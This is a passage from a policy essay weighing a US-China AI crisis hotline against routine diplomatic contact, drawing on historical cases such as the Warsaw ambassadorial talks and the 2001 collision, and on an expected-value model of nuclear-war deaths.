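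Even if contacts survive, they may be the wrong people in a crisis. Zhao explains that messages on China's hotlines with other governments go first to a telecommunications office in the leadership's compound in Beijing, which forwards them. He thinks routine and crisis communications probably go to different offices and people, though he acknowledges that little public information is available. If he is right, an American official could exchange AI test messages with a Chinese counterpart for five years and then find somebody else in charge during an emergency.

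Experience with test calls on the Defense Telephone Link supports the same conclusion. An AI line could instead follow the example of the satellite collision link by having the same specialists handle both drills and real incidents.

Officials also change jobs. If each has a one-in-three chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a pair are still in place after three years is about 9%. If the two governments had ten such pairs, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was intact. Regular meetings help because officials can introduce their successors. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for China who would stay on when the president changes.

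The collision of April 2001 was an early test of this step. The maritime agreement was three years old, yet the American ambassador spent most of a day trying to get an answer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) reports that two members of Congress, Bob Smith and Dana Rohrabacher, cited the crisis in December 2001 as evidence that military exchanges had failed to reduce tensions. One collision can't show that the exchanges were useless, because nobody knows how many others they prevented. But the delay suggests that regular meetings between officers don't give an ambassador access to the foreign ministry.

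Smith and Rohrabacher also complained that the exchanges lacked reciprocity and gave the Chinese military useful information. Congress had already listed 12 areas in 1999, such as nuclear operations and surveillance, where contacts must not expose too much. The risk was evident in 2014, when China sent four ships to take part in an American-led naval exercise near Hawaii and another to collect intelligence.

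Routine contact can still be useful when nobody on the other side is allowed to answer officially. An official who knows her counterpart can explain what her president meant by an angry speech, or hear what the other government fears. The best-documented case is the role unofficial contacts played before the Milley call of 2020.

### Contact without a hotline

Skeptics can accept most of this and reply that none of it required a hotline. The United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations in the 1950s, and President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times, by some counts. Yet their ambassadors began meeting in August 1955, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw. By February 1970 they had held 136 meetings and reached only one agreement, on letting civilians return home. Freeman and McFarland report that the talks may have been little more than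 "structured shouting matches" but are credited with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments.

One of those moments came in June 1962, when Beijing feared that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, would invade the mainland with American help. The American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, in Warsaw that Washington wouldn't support an attack. Wang later recalled that the assurance had mattered a good deal in Beijing. President Kennedy made a similar statement in public a few days later, so it is hard to say how much the private one added.

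The ambassadors' talks also lapsed at times. They had been suspended for months when China began shelling islands held by the Nationalists in August 1958, and they resumed about three weeks later. In December 1969, after nearly two years without a meeting, the American ambassador in Warsaw at least knew whom to approach, and he ran after Chinese diplomats as they left a fashion show to propose new talks. Zhao writes that Beijing also sent messages through Pakistan and Romania in this period.

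Track 2 dialogues have been steadier than official ones. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of meetings in neutral countries between Brookings experts and a center at Tsinghua University. In *From Geneva* (Hass 2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Conversations like these continued through the long gap in official AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable given the growing number of AI incidents.

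It is harder to show what the unofficial talks achieve. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the writers' six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing that April, when they discussed loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives. They call this groundwork for serious dialogue, and the two presidents agreed on an official dialogue weeks later. But AI was already going to be on the summit's agenda, so the trip may not have affected that decision.

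Unofficial experts also can't commit a government to anything. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement," even if it starts modestly. Politics can disrupt unofficial channels too. The US Institute of Peace, where Freeman and McFarland both worked, supported such exchanges until it was shut down.

The skeptics are largely right that routine contact doesn't need a hotline to be useful. The naval reviews, the ambassadors' talks and the Track 2 meetings were all useful without a dedicated crisis line, so proponents can credit a hotline only with what it adds to such contact.

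The best reply is that officials keep meeting when they have shared work. The navies had a new list of incidents to discuss every year, while the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had no shared task and never met again. Running a line would give AI officials shared work, because they would have to write procedures, send test messages and review mistakes, but joint exercises might do the same. The argument from habits therefore supports a line within a working dialogue, which Godek and Elmgren propose, much more strongly than a line on its own.

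### Can a tiny chance of success justify a line?

Another reply to the skeptics is that the stakes are so high that even a very small benefit from a hotline would justify one. Founders Pledge modeled a hotline that could survive a nuclear war, which existing ones might not. It assumed a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with 1 million deaths in a limited war and 1 billion in an all-out war. It also assumed that 20% of wars would become all-out without a working line. With one, leaders would stop the escalation in one in a thousand of those cases, reducing the share of wars that become all-out to 19.98%.

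The first two columns below show the result. The third adds the possibility that the line makes war very slightly more likely:

| | No working line | Working line | Working line that encourages risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly chance of nuclear war** | 1% | 1% | 1.001% |
| **Chance that it becomes all-out** | 20% | 19.98% | 19.98% |
| **Expected deaths per war** | 200.8 million | 200.6 million | 200.6 million |
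| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,008,000 | 2,006,002 | 2,008,008 |

The line makes each war about a thousandth less deadly, which saves about 2,000 expected lives a year. That would be excellent value for something so cheap. But the benefit disappears if wars also become a thousandth more frequent. That is a rise in the annual chance of war from 1% to 1.001%, or one extra war in 100,000 years.

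Nobody could ever detect such a small change in the historical record. The expected-value argument therefore doesn't answer the moral-hazard objection that a line encourages risk-taking. It holds only if the line's effect on risk-taking is even smaller than its effect on escalation, and both numbers are guesses. Founders Pledge acknowledges it doesn't know whether hotlines raise or lower the risk of escalation. It also suggests leaders might be more cautious if they weren't sure they could still talk during a war.

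A larger benefit could withstand a larger increase in the chance of war. If the line stopped escalation in one case in a hundred, it would save about 20,000 expected lives a year, and the chance of war would have to rise to about 1.01% to cancel that. In the earlier example of surveillance patrols, a hotline led to 14% more crises but made each one a third less damaging, so it was still worth having.

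By the same arithmetic, if regular meetings reduced the chance of war from 1% to 0.999%, they would save about 2,000 expected lives a year, even if no one ever used the line in a crisis. This estimate is just as much a guess, but the naval reviews provide at least some evidence that meetings can make dangerous encounters rarer.

The worst outcome would be a line that both governments trust and that then fails in a crisis, because they would have taken the extra risks and got no help. Routine testing could make this more likely if years of successful test messages convinced officials that their leaders would answer too. The governments could reduce the danger by occasionally holding unannounced drills in which a senior official, not just the operator, has to reply within an hour.
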